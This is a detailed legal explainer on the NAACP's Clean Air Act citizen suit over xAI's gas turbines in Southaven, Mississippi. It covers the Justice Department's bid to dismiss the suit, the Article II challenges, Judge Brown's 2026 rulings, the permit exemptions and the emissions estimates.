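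Congress let citizens sue under the Clean Air Act because it did not want to rely on officials alone to enforce it. A defender of the department could say that voters, not judges, should hold a President to account for enforcement choices. That is a serious view of how government should work, and the department argues that the Constitution supports it. But for its statutory argument, the department has to show that Congress wrote this view into the Act.

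### How can the government stop a citizen suit?

Congress gave the government one way to block a citizen suit, the diligent prosecution bar, which applies when the government is already pursuing its own case in court. But neither the EPA nor Mississippi had sued xAI when the NAACP's 60-day notice period ended.

The department says the bar supports its position. It argues that because the EPA can displace citizens by suing, Congress must have wanted the EPA's judgment to come first, including a judgment not to sue. But a general right to dismiss citizen suits would make the bar nearly pointless, because no administration would pay for a diligent lawsuit to keep citizens out of court if a short objection would do the same.

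The department's better point is that, under the bar, a President who thinks a company should be left alone can stop a citizen suit only by having the government sue the company itself. That suit need not be tough. The department quotes a 2007 decision in which the Tenth Circuit said that a diligent prosecution does not have to "be far-reaching or zealous". So the EPA could in theory have sued xAI in March, settled on lenient terms and blocked the NAACP's suit. If the law allows that, it is hard to see why it should forbid the government to reach nearly the same result openly.

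To bring even a lenient case, the EPA would have to allege publicly that xAI broke the law. xAI would have to accept some terms for complying, the public could comment on them, and a judge would have to approve them. The neighbors would probably get some pollution controls, though these might be weaker than they wanted. If the government instead dismisses the suit, the neighbors get none, and nobody has to say whether the turbines were legal.

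In June, the government may still have been able to end the NAACP's suit by suing xAI itself, negotiating a settlement and asking Judge Brown to treat the NAACP's claims as resolved. The Justice Department cites a 1990 Eighth Circuit decision in which an EPA settlement displaced citizens who had sued first. But the government would have had to seek some relief from xAI, and the department told the court that any relief at all would be "highly detrimental" to federal policy and the public interest.

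Other judges have recently insisted on the bar's wording. A district court had dismissed environmental groups' suit against Suncor Energy, an oil company, under the diligent prosecution bar. In August, the Tenth Circuit (2026) found that the lower court's analysis had departed from the text Congress enacted. The decision does not bind judges in Mississippi, and the issue was different, because nobody in Southaven claims that the bar applies. But if judges read the existing exception this strictly, they are unlikely to accept a new one that Congress did not enact.

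### What did Judge Brown decide?

Judge Brown granted the first part of the government's request by holding that the EPA's administrator may intervene, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). She treated control of the case as a separate question. What the government may do after it intervenes is "another matter", she wrote, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

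The judge accepted that the EPA is a primary enforcer of the Clean Air Act but did not accept the conclusion the Justice Department drew from this. According to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026), she wrote that the agency's role does not give the federal government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation". She added that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the law.

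Given the words "for whatever reason", it doesn't matter on Judge Brown's reading whether the department failed to enforce the Act or, as it claimed, made a considered choice not to. Citizens may sue whether an agency is short of staff, has overlooked the problem, or has studied it and decided to do nothing. She also found, Moltzen reports, that Congress had specified one way for government enforcement to block a citizen suit, the diligent prosecution bar.

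#### Why was national security irrelevant?

Moltzen also reports that Judge Brown called the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion to dismiss. This follows from the department's argument that the Act gives the government a right to dismiss. The government needs no reason to use that right if it exists, and a good reason cannot create it if it doesn't. Whether Stanley is correct about Grok therefore doesn't affect the motion.

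Judge Brown's finding is narrow. She did not say that Stanley was mistaken, that the Pentagon could manage without xAI, or that security would be irrelevant to a decision on shutting down the turbines. The department can hardly complain that she ignored its evidence on this motion, because it had told her that the evidence should not determine the result.

#### The amendment that Congress rejected

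In 1990, while revising the Clean Air Act, Congress voted down an amendment that, Moltzen reports, would have let the EPA's administrator join a citizen suit, take over as plaintiff on any claim for civil penalties and end the citizen's own claim for those penalties.

Judge Brown wrote that the rejected amendment showed, at most, that some members of the 1990 Congress believed existing law did not let the administrator end a citizen's claim. She did not treat it as proof that Congress had refused to give the government the power it now claims. Judges have good reason to be cautious about rejected amendments, because legislators may vote against a proposal because they dislike it, because they think the law already covers it, or because of a bargain over another part of the bill. Her limited reading also makes the ruling easier to uphold on appeal, since an appeals court could ignore the amendment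 and still agree with her reading of the text.

But the 1990 proposal was narrower than the power the department now claims. It covered only penalties, and it would have made the EPA the plaintiff on those claims. The department wants to end the request for an injunction as well, without taking over any part of the suit. Its argument is strongest on penalties, because that money goes to the Treasury, and it is odd for a private group to demand payment on behalf of a government that doesn't want it. An order to install pollution controls, however, directly benefits the people who breathe the air. The department says there is "no plausible basis" for treating a suit that seeks both kinds of relief differently from one that seeks only penalties, but whoever drafted the 1990 amendment evidently thought penalties could be handled separately.

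#### Could the judge read the Act differently?

As a fallback, the department argued that citizen suits that proceed over the President's objection raise serious constitutional doubts. Courts try to avoid interpreting a law in a way that raises such doubts if another interpretation is reasonably available, and the department argued that reading a right of dismissal into the Act would remove the doubts.

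Judge Brown rejected both parts of this argument. In passages Earthjustice quotes, she wrote that no "fairly possible" interpretation of the Act would let the United States dismiss a citizen suit on its own, and that she "does not share" the department's constitutional doubts. Either finding would have been enough, because a court can adopt a reading to avoid constitutional doubts only if those doubts are serious and the statute's words allow that reading. Even if the Fifth Circuit disagrees with her about the Constitution, it will still have to find wording in the Act that supports a right of dismissal.

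### Why did the government appeal before it had lost?

The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit a month before Judge Brown issued her order. At a telephone status conference in August, she had said that she intended to deny dismissal, but she did not issue a written ruling then. On September 18 the government appealed what it called a "constructive denial" of its motion, meaning that by not ruling she had in effect denied it. It also asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case in the meantime.

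The government described the delay as a refusal to let it intervene so that it could try to bring the larger question of dismissal before the appeals court early. Federal appeals courts mostly wait until a case is over before they review it, but someone who is refused permission to join a case can usually appeal at once.

The Fifth Circuit refused the pause shortly before October 19. Earthjustice said the court refused because Judge Brown had not yet ruled. Abre' Conner, who directs the NAACP's environmental and climate justice work, said the appeals court had recognized the importance of "Civil Procedure 101". Judge Brown agreed in her order that the appeal was premature, because her remarks on the telephone were not a ruling.

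The Fifth Circuit's refusal to step in early is weak evidence of what it thinks of the department's argument, because the judges could have declined whether they found the argument strong or weak. Eight members of that court have signed a dissent that treats citizen suits as dependent on the government's consent, so the NAACP cannot count on the same result there.

The written order also took away the basis of the September appeal. Judge Brown let the government join the case, so it can no longer challenge its exclusion. It can still object to her refusal to dismiss the case, but parties ordinarily have to wait until the end of a lawsuit to appeal that kind of decision.

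### Why did the government then sue the NAACP?

Judge Brown told the Justice Department to file a pleading by October 23 if it wanted to take part in the case. Rule 24 requires a pleading from anyone who intervenes, setting out the party's claims or defenses. The department had joined as a plaintiff but sought nothing from xAI, and nobody had sued it, so it had no claims or defenses to set out.

On October 23 the Justice Department filed a crossclaim against the NAACP, which is a claim against a party on one's own side of a lawsuit. Moltzen reports that the department asks the court to declare that the right to intervene in a citizen suit includes the right to dismiss it, and that this case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". The department also seeks its legal costs. It again quotes Stanley on munitions and targets, and it cites Governor Reeves's warning that a shutdown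 would disrupt Mississippi's economy, though its legal theory, as in June, does not depend on either statement.

The crossclaim repeats an argument that Judge Brown had rejected four days earlier, so the department is probably preparing an appeal rather than expecting her to accept it. Unlike a motion, a crossclaim is a claim of the government's own, so if Judge Brown rejects it, she could enter a final judgment on that claim alone. The government could then appeal to the Fifth Circuit without waiting for a trial over the turbines. It could also try other routes to an early appeal, but those are hard to win.

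Judge Brown's October 30 ruling on xAI's own motion further weakens the crossclaim's prospects in her court. xAI had argued that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, and Stan reports that she disagreed. The ruling does not quite settle the crossclaim, because xAI attacked citizen suits in general, while the department says that they become a problem when the President objects to one. But she had already written on October 19, with the President's objection before her, that she did not share the department's doubts.

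As of late November, Earthjustice's list of developments showed no ruling on the crossclaim. Until a court rules otherwise, the government can file briefs, offer evidence and oppose an order to stop the turbines, but it cannot end the suit on its own.

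## Does the Constitution allow citizens to enforce pollution law against the President's wishes?

Judge Brown ruled on October 30, 2026, that it does, rejecting xAI's claim that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act violate Article II of the Constitution. Eleven days earlier, she had refused to let the government end the NAACP's case. When the Justice Department made its own version of the claim in June, no court had adopted the central argument, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, and it departed from the federal government's earlier positions. Higher courts may still accept the argument. Several Supreme Court justices and eight Fifth Circuit judges have voiced doubts about private groups that seek public fines.

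### How does the argument get from the Constitution to a fine?

Article II's Vesting Clause gives "the executive Power" to a President, and its Take Care Clause requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Neither clause mentions lawsuits, so the U.S. Department of Justice has to explain how they apply to the turbines in Southaven.

The argument against letting citizens enforce pollution law over the President's objection starts with *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court wrote that all of the executive power belongs to the President. The next step is that enforcing a law includes deciding when to leave a violation alone. This step relies on a 2013 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, about the President's power not to bring charges, and on a 2021 appeals ruling that treats civil cases the same way. The last step is that a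 fine paid to the Treasury punishes a wrong against the public, so anyone who asks a court for such a fine is using the President's power and may not do so while the President objects.

The NAACP can accept most of this, because it hasn't asked a court to make the EPA sue xAI. The EPA remains free to take no action against the turbines. The dispute is over whether a neighbor who asks a judge to fine a polluter is using the government's power or her own.

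The department concedes that Congress may let injured people sue under some federal laws, even when the purpose is to supplement government enforcement. For example, workers sue over discrimination, and businesses sue over antitrust violations. The department says those cases are different because the plaintiffs get something personal, such as back pay or damages. Clean Air Act plaintiffs get no money, though a court can direct up to $100,000 of the penalties to local projects that benefit health or the environment.

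This distinction is less clear than it looks. A business that wins an antitrust case collects three times its losses, and the extra two-thirds is meant to punish and deter, much like a fine. The NAACP is also seeking an order to stop the pollution, which is personal relief for someone who lives next to it. Judges were granting neighbors' requests for such orders against smoky factories long before Congress passed the Clean Air Act.

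One case the department cites, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), supports the NAACP about as much as it supports the government. The Supreme Court wrote that the executive branch chooses how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers, but it was explaining why people could not sue a credit bureau over a violation that had not harmed them. Consumers whose misleading credit reports had reached other companies could sue. By that reasoning, the nurse who lives near the turbines has a claim of her own, because the plant affects her.

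The department also objects that the diligent prosecution bar in effect forces the President to prosecute, which Congress may not do. This overstates the bar's effect, because the President can stay out of the case. The Act requires him to sue only if he wants to stop a citizen from suing. Whether that requirement is an unconstitutional burden depends, again, on whose power the citizen is using.

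State enforcement also poses a problem for the department's argument, because governors enforce federally approved air rules but do not answer to the President. The department replies that the federal government has used state officers, with the states' consent, since its founding, and that the EPA oversees the state plans. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that the President's claim to "all" of the executive power has exceptions, which history and some federal supervision can justify. Most of the case law is about whether citizen suits have enough history or supervision behind them.

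### How does xAI's argument differ from the government's?

xAI made the more drastic claim. E&E News quotes it as arguing that the citizen-suit provision "itself violates Article II". If that is right, the provision is void, and nobody can use it even when the President is happy for them to.

The Justice Department asked Judge Brown to read into the Act a government right to dismiss citizen suits, rather than strike down any part of it. This required the department to show only that the constitutional doubts were serious, whereas xAI had to show that the provision was invalid. Under the government's reading, citizen suits could proceed only if the administration in office allowed them.

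The legal scholar Steve Vladeck reads the government's filing as a constitutional objection to all Clean Air Act citizen suits, which he considers even more significant than its national security claim. The department objects only to suits that continue against the government's wishes, but its reasoning is hard to limit to those. If asking for a public fine is an executive act, it is one whether or not the government objects. The department would probably answer that the power to step in gives the President enough control, even if he seldom uses it.

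The two arguments also differ in whether Congress could undo a ruling that accepted them. If a court interpreted the Act to include a right of dismissal, Congress could amend the Act to remove that right, but it could not do so if the Supreme Court held that Article II required it.

### What did the Supreme Court leave open in *Laidlaw*?

The Supreme Court came closest to addressing this question in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and repeatedly discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. Environmental groups sued under the Clean Water Act, and a trial judge imposed a fine of $405,800, payable to the Treasury.

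Laidlaw argued that the groups had no stake in a fine they would never receive. Its argument rested on Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes, in which the plaintiff has suffered an injury that the court can remedy. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the groups could seek the fine because it would discourage Laidlaw from polluting again and so protect people who used the river.

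That decision settles the Article III question for the NAACP's request for penalties. The department accepts that it binds Judge Brown, but has reserved the right to argue in a higher court that *Laidlaw* was wrong. The department also says, with good reason, that the decision doesn't settle any Article II question. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted with the majority but wrote separately that public fines sought by private litigants raised "[d]ifficult and fundamental questions" under Article II. He thought those questions should wait for a later case because the parties had hardly discussed them.

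The department takes much of its language from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined. Scalia complained that the law turned an environmental group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA". He found it "constitutionally bizarre" that elected officials could lose the discretion to leave a violation alone. Fortune (2026) also quotes his complaint that citizen suits turn law enforcement over to private citizens. A dissent is not binding, however, and Scalia expressly declined to decide the Article II question.

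The Justice Department had supported the *Laidlaw* suit from the start, as the majority pointed out in answering Scalia. The justices therefore did not have to consider what happens when the President opposes a citizen suit.

### Why did the Fifth Circuit allow private fraud suits?

The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Brown, has rejected an Article II challenge to private enforcement, but in a case about fraud. In *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital* (2001), the full court upheld private suits under the False Claims Act, the law at issue in *Polansky*, holding that Article II does not make lawsuits by the executive branch the only way to enforce federal law.

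That sentence, if read broadly, would defeat the arguments of both xAI and the government. The department says the sentence depends on two features of fraud suits that citizen suits lack.

In *Riley*, the Fifth Circuit gave weight to the government's ability to take over a fraud suit or dismiss it. The Clean Air Act has no such provision for citizen suits. That hurts the department's statutory argument but helps its constitutional one, because the less control Congress gave the President over citizen suits, the less they resemble the suits the court approved.

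The other feature is that early Congresses passed laws letting informers sue over offenses against the public and keep part of the fine. The *Riley* judges treated the Founders' acceptance of such suits as good evidence that the suits were constitutional. The department says there is no similar tradition of private people seeking fines that go entirely to the government. According to MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026), the NAACP disputed this in July, arguing that private suits like its own have antecedents in the common law, the body of rules that judges developed case by case.

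An eighteenth-century informer might have suffered no harm and sued only for the reward, whereas the nurse in Southaven says the turbines harm her, and she will receive no reward. If the Constitution permits the informer's suit, it's not obvious from the department's history why it should forbid hers. The best reply is that the informer owned a share of the money and so was partly collecting his own debt, while xAI's entire fine would belong to the United States. That is a reasonable point about property, but it has little to do with the President's control over enforcement, which Article II is supposed to protect.

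*Riley* may be challenged. In March 2026 the department filed a brief in another Fifth Circuit fraud case, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, and in the xAI case it cites that brief on the long history of private fraud suits. Any retreat from *Riley* would hurt the NAACP, because the government has less control over citizen suits than over private fraud suits. A decision that reaffirmed *Riley* on historical grounds alone would help the NAACP less than a broader ruling, since the department could still argue that citizen suits have no such history.

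### How did the Fifth Circuit split over ExxonMobil?

The Fifth Circuit's judges were closely divided on this question in *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil* (2024). Two environmental groups had won a $14.25 million penalty over air pollution from Exxon's refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas. The full court left the penalty in place, but neither side's view of Article II won a majority.

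Judge Jones dissented for herself and seven colleagues. In a footnote, she warned that citizen suits have the "potential to usurp" the executive branch's main role in prosecution. Judge Eugene Davis, writing for himself and six others, saw no Article II problem. According to the Justice Department's summary of his opinion, his reasons were that the Clean Air Act sets clear limits on what citizens can do, that the United States supported the suit, and that Congress wanted citizens to help enforce the law.

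In Southaven the United States opposes the suit, so only two of Davis's reasons remain: Congress's wishes and the Act's limits on citizen suits. Congress's wishes carry little weight against a constitutional objection, because the dispute is about whether the Constitution allows what Congress wants. The argument would therefore rest mostly on the Act's limits, such as the 60-day notice and the diligent prosecution bar. These limits are real, but the government used none of them to block the NAACP.

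Still, federal support is a strange reason for upholding a law, because a statute's constitutionality does not usually depend on who is President. Davis may have meant only that nobody could claim the suit interfered with the President when the President's own lawyers supported the plaintiffs. If so, the seven judges have not yet given their view of a case like this one.

Jones's dissent may not amount to eight votes for the government. A judge can join a dissent without being ready to strike down a law because of one footnote, and "potential to usurp" describes only a risk. But if all eight judges did agree with the department and were still sitting, they would need one more vote for a majority of the full 17-seat Fifth Circuit.

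### What did Judge Brown hold on October 30?

xAI raised three objections to the NAACP's right to sue, apart from its argument that the turbines needed no permits, which the judge also rejected. She ruled against it on each one, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

The judge held that the NAACP has "statutory standing", meaning that it is among those Congress allowed to sue. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) also highlights this holding. The Act lets "any person" sue "on his own behalf", and xAI probably relied on those last words when it objected to the NAACP suing for its members. Article III still requires the NAACP to prove harm to a real member.

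Judge Brown reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue for themselves and in their own names over their own injuries, and that the penalties help to remedy those injuries. As Stan quotes her, "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power". If she is right, a suit by the NAACP against xAI takes no Article II power from the President, who still decides whether the United States sues the company.

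The first half of her reason is also a response to the department's comparison with *Riley*. A whistleblower in a fraud case sues in the government's name over the government's loss, so it makes sense to let the government end the case. There is less reason to give the government that control over a citizen suit, because the plaintiff is suing over her own injury.

Her point about penalties is easier to attack. It borrows the reasoning of *Laidlaw*, in which the Supreme Court held that a fine helps the neighbors by deterring more pollution. The department had warned her in a footnote not to apply that reasoning, which concerns Article III, to Article II. A penalty can benefit a plaintiff and still be the government's job to seek. Jailing a burglar also protects the people he robbed, for example, but they can't prosecute him in federal court. And the maximum fine depends on how many days xAI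 broke the law, not on how much a particular neighbor suffered.

The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving government power to private parties without official supervision. If the NAACP isn't using government power, an objection based on this doctrine fails for the same reason as the Article II claim. A citizen group also can't impose anything on xAI. It can only ask a judge to decide whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay. The Fifth Circuit has been more receptive to this kind of argument than most courts. In 2024 it struck down the charges that fund federal phone and internet subsidies, partly because a private company helped to calculate them, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025.

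### How might the argument fare on appeal?

The constitutional question could reach the Fifth Circuit through an appeal over the government's crossclaim, which, Bot Mutiny reported, repeats the Article II argument. xAI ordinarily needs special permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss before the case ends. But if Judge Brown ordered it to turn off the turbines before then, xAI could appeal that order immediately and raise the Article II argument in that appeal.

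Three judges would normally hear the appeal first. *Riley* binds them, though they could accept the department's view that it covers only fraud suits. The full Fifth Circuit could overrule *Riley*. The department would struggle to find a more favorable appeals court. Beveridge & Diamond expected that the department's claim "could quickly be before" both the Fifth Circuit and the Supreme Court.

The department can cite a fair number of sympathetic opinions by Supreme Court justices. It cites Kennedy, who has retired; Scalia, who died in 2016; Thomas, who joined Scalia's dissent; and Justice Samuel Alito. Alito's opinion is weaker support because it concerned Amtrak's role in setting railroad standards, not citizen suits. *Polansky*, the 2023 fraud case, is more telling. Thomas wrote there that private fraud suits may well conflict with Article II, and Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Amy Coney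 Barrett, said the Court should take up the question in a suitable case. Because the government can dismiss private fraud suits but not citizen suits, justices who doubt the fraud suits are unlikely to be more comfortable with citizen suits.

Richard Lazarus, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that the Supreme Court is "more like Scalia's court since he died" than it was when Scalia was alive. He said people who lost the cases in which Scalia dissented are now hurrying back to court, hoping for a better result.

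The Supreme Court further strengthened presidential control of federal agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which arose from the President's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A commentator for the Yale Journal on Regulation calls the decision "a decisive step" and uses the xAI case to argue that the theory behind it has even larger consequences than people realize. But *Slaughter* is about officials who work for the government. It helps the department show that executive power belongs to the President, which hardly anyone in the xAI case disputes, but not that a private plaintiff is using that power.

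The penalties are probably the part of the NAACP's case most at risk. Kennedy's and Scalia's relevant worries were about public fines, and a cautious majority could bar citizens from collecting fines for the Treasury over the President's objection but still let them seek orders that stop pollution. The justices would then not have to strike down the whole provision or invent a right of dismissal that Congress never wrote.

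Even that outcome could badly damage this suit. An appeal could easily last beyond July 2027, when the last temporary turbines are due to be removed, and leave little for a court to shut down. The NAACP's claim for past violations would consist largely of penalties, the remedy an Article II ruling is most likely to take away.

### What would happen to other citizen suits?

If the Article II argument succeeded, it would affect far more than data centers. Greenberg Traurig notes that nearly every major federal environmental law has a citizen-suit provision. The Justice Department's brief lists several, covering water pollution, endangered species, hazardous waste and the cleanup of contaminated land. It says these provisions are similar to the Clean Air Act's and that decisions about one can guide decisions about the others. The department makes this point to persuade the court to apply water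 pollution cases to xAI, but a ruling that accepted the Article II argument in the xAI case would become a precedent for water pollution cases in the same way.

Defendants could use the precedent whether or not their case involved national security, because Article II gives the President the same executive power over a sewage plant as over a data center that serves the Pentagon.

The scope of the effects would depend on which argument won. A ruling limited to fines would barely affect the Endangered Species Act, under which citizens can seek court orders but not penalties. The department's broader claim, that the President may decide that a violation "should not be the object of suit at all", would cover court orders as well. If xAI's argument won, citizens would lose the right to sue polluters even under a President who wanted their help. Suits that force the EPA to meet a legal deadline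 might survive, because those plaintiffs are not punishing anyone on the government's behalf.

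## Did the turbines need permits in the first place?

Judge Brown ruled on October 30, 2026, that Mississippi's exemption for "mobile sources" does not cover the turbines. If she had ruled the other way, xAI could have defeated the NAACP's two permit claims without relying on Article II or the Pentagon. The request to stop the turbines during the case would then have failed too, because it rests on those two claims. The formaldehyde claim would also have been at risk, because the federal limit it relies on applies only to stationary turbines.

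### What did Mississippi tell xAI?

The state regulator exempted the turbines in July 2025 because they would stay on trailers and leave within twelve months. According to the NAACP, neither xAI's letter nor the regulator's reply cited any law that exempts a pollution source because it is temporary.

The regulator's answer seems to have followed its normal practice. Route Fifty reports that mobile generators in Mississippi do not need an air permit if they run for less than a year. According to IBTimes UK, xAI argued in its June motion that the regulator had already treated the turbines as exempt mobile sources.

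In April, the law blog Green Building Law Update made perhaps the fullest public case for xAI and predicted that the company would probably win. It argued that equipment in place for less than a year often falls outside the permit system, that the EPA has delegated much of the Act's enforcement to Mississippi, and that citizens can sue only over an existing rule. It also noted that developers across the country use temporary turbines while they wait for a grid connection.

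This is partly fair, because a company that asks its regulator a question and gets a written answer has done much of what the public would want. But the first three turbines were on site within a week of xAI's letter, so the company had almost certainly arranged for them before it had the answer.

The answer also depended on the rule behind it, because a state official cannot add an exemption to a federally approved plan by letter. A state's opinion that no permit is needed doesn't stop a court from checking. The NAACP cites a 2002 Ninth Circuit decision that let citizens sue over a mussel farm in Washington State even though the state had decided that the farm needed no permit. The judges then examined the law themselves and agreed with the farm.

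xAI also seems to have outstayed the twelve months. The NAACP says that 18 turbines were in place by the end of August 2025. In October 2026, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that it had removed "nearly a dozen". Even if all of those came from the first 18, at least half a dozen had by then been in Southaven for more than 13 months.

### Can a turbine on a trailer be a mobile source?

Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources but does not define them, so the NAACP uses the definition in the EPA's regulations, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. The turbines are not vehicles, because they cannot drive and do not carry anything. They could therefore qualify only as nonroad engines, a category that includes portable machines such as the generators on building sites.

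The federal definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to a new source performance standard. The EPA sets these national emission limits under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, each for one type of new industrial equipment. The standard for gas turbines applies to those that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of fuel an hour.

xAI's turbines are far above that cutoff. The original 27 can generate 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. If they turn 35 percent of the energy in their fuel into electricity, which is a reasonable guess for machines of this size, each one burns

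18.3 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 52 megawatts of fuel ≈ 180 MMBtu an hour,

or about 18 times the cutoff.

xAI could object that this is circular. The standard covers only stationary turbines, so a turbine that moves never falls under it. But the EPA's definition anticipates the objection. A turbine is stationary if it is not self-propelled and is not meant to travel while it works, and the EPA adds that it may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability". A trailer therefore makes no difference unless the turbine generates power while somebody tows it down the road.

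The state's twelve-month test probably comes from the same federal definition, under which a portable engine stops being a nonroad engine if it stays in one place for more than twelve months. Coverage under section 111 is a separate way to lose that status, so a turbine it covers would not qualify as a nonroad engine even if it moved within twelve months.

Excluding mobile sources from state permitting makes sense because the EPA limits pollution from trucks, bulldozers and the like through standards that their manufacturers must meet. But the EPA has not adopted such standards for nonroad turbines. If xAI's turbines counted as mobile, they would need neither a state permit nor an engine certified to meet federal emission standards.

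#### Size, weight and concrete

The NAACP also relies on the turbines' size and how they are installed. One common model at the site is 14 feet tall and almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and another weighs more than 400,000. They stand on concrete pads, with gas lines, water lines and 17 transformers. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs as saying "there is nothing 'mobile' about" the plant.

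The argument from the turbines' size is vivid but legally weaker than the one from the definition, because xAI brought the turbines in on trailers and has since removed some of them. A test based on size would also leave judges arguing about where to set the weight limit.

The concrete and pipes matter more to another defense xAI could raise, that parking a row of trailers isn't construction. The PSD program, which covers large new sources, forbids a company to "begin actual construction" without a permit, and the phrase means work "of a permanent nature". The NAACP answers that pouring slabs, laying gas lines and putting up exhaust stacks count as construction, even if the turbines will later be removed. It also argues that otherwise a company could run a rotating fleet of turbines forever and never need a permit.

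#### Does it help that the turbines are temporary?

Mississippi's regulator also said the turbines needed no permits because they were temporary, but that does not appear to exempt them under the state plan. For facilities that will be at a site only temporarily, the plan expressly lets the state's permit board issue a single permit covering several locations. That provision would have little purpose if temporary facilities needed no permit.

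Officials across the state line treated similar equipment differently. Shelby County, Tennessee, issued xAI a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, and xAI uses the same model in Southaven. The permit requires the best available control technology. For nitrogen oxides, that is selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn them into nitrogen and water. The comparison supports the NAACP's case, but not decisively, because the permit covered fewer than half of the 35 turbines the NAACP counted at Colossus 1.

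### What did the EPA say about temporary turbines in 2026?

In January 2026, EPA (2026) replaced its performance standard for new gas turbines and added a category for temporary ones. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* described the rule as the end of xAI's legal justification. *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), published four months later by the law firm Clark Hill, drew the opposite conclusion.

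TechSpot was more accurate about the turbines already in Southaven. In a passage the NAACP quotes, the EPA said it had historically regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources. The word "historically" hurts xAI's case because it presents this as a view the EPA already held when the turbines arrived.

Clark Hill was describing a future possibility. The rule could let some turbines count as nonroad engines, but Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* (2026) explains that nobody can use this exemption until the EPA adopts nonroad emission standards for turbines. According to Clark Hill, the agency still had not issued its definition of a "mobile source turbine" in late May. If it does, a future data center might lawfully do what xAI says it was doing, but xAI would struggle to use such a rule to excuse turbines it installed in 2025.

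The temporary category is available now, but it does not cancel a state's requirement to get a permit before building. It is a subdivision of *stationary* turbines and determines which national emission limit a turbine must meet. It covers turbines of up to 850 MMBtu an hour, so xAI's average Southaven unit would be small enough. A turbine that stays on site for more than 24 months can never qualify, according to EPA's fact sheet on the rule, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

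The rule as a whole favored turbine owners. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, it requires catalytic controls only on new, large turbines that run at more than 45 percent of capacity over a year. The Biden administration had recommended them for all stationary combustion turbines. However, the national standards are only a minimum, and a PSD permit can impose stricter limits.

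Green Building Law Update argued that courts would hesitate to punish xAI while the rules were unsettled, and mistakenly said in April that the new standards were not yet in effect. The rule listed January 15 as its effective date, and a later notice, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), listed March 16. Both dates were before the NAACP sued, and the older standard already covered gas turbines.

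EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin signed the rule on January 9. Six months later, as Kanu and Wittenberg reported, he joined the Justice Department's motion to dismiss the NAACP's case. The rule is among the best evidence that the turbines are stationary, but joining the motion didn't formally contradict it, because the government argued that it may end a citizen suit whether or not the company broke the law.

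### How far above the thresholds is the plant?

Mississippi requires a basic construction permit for any stationary source, even a small one. The other two claims depend on how much the plant could emit. The estimates below come from the NAACP's engineering analysis, except the formaldehyde figure for 27 turbines, which comes from Earthjustice. The last column gives the allegations about the enlarged plant reported in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

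| Tons per year | Major-source threshold | 27 turbines | 33 turbines | Enlarged plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 250 | 1,733 | 2,508 | over 5,000 |
| Carbon monoxide | 250 | 588 | 837 | – |
| Fine particles | 250 | 182 | 236 | – |
| Formaldehyde | 10 | 19 | – | 47 |

For nitrogen oxides the result is not close. The 27 turbines come to almost seven times the threshold:

1,733 ÷ 250 ≈ 6.9.

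That is about 64 tons per turbine, so four average turbines would qualify as a major source. The enlarged plant would reach at least 20 times the threshold. Even if xAI disputed the engineer's assumptions and cut the estimate by three-quarters, the original plant would still exceed the threshold.

xAI has more room to argue about formaldehyde. The original plant's estimated 19 tons is nearly twice the 10-ton threshold for a single hazardous pollutant, so halving the estimate would put the plant just under it. The enlarged plant's estimated 47 tons would be 4.7 times the threshold.

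All of these are estimates of *potential* emissions, meaning what the plant could release if it ran at full capacity all year, so headlines that the plant "emits" 5,000 tons are overstated. The law uses potential emissions because regulators must decide on a permit before a plant exists. A company can lower its figure by accepting an enforceable cap on its hours or its pollution. The original 27 turbines would have stayed under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides if xAI had limited them to the equivalent of about 53 days a year at full power. But a permit is the usual way to make such a cap binding, and xAI didn't have one.

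The NAACP claims that turbines in Southaven may release ten times as much nitrogen oxide as they should, a figure that assumes catalytic controls would remove 90 percent of the gas. By the NAACP's own account, the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines already had appropriate controls, so the tenfold figure can apply only to the other 19.

### What is the evidence of harm to health?

The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the 11-county Memphis area. Its comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because it sets the potential emissions of xAI's original plant against the 743 tons that the next-largest source actually released in a year. Still, xAI's 27 turbines would pass 743 tons at about 43 percent of their potential emissions.

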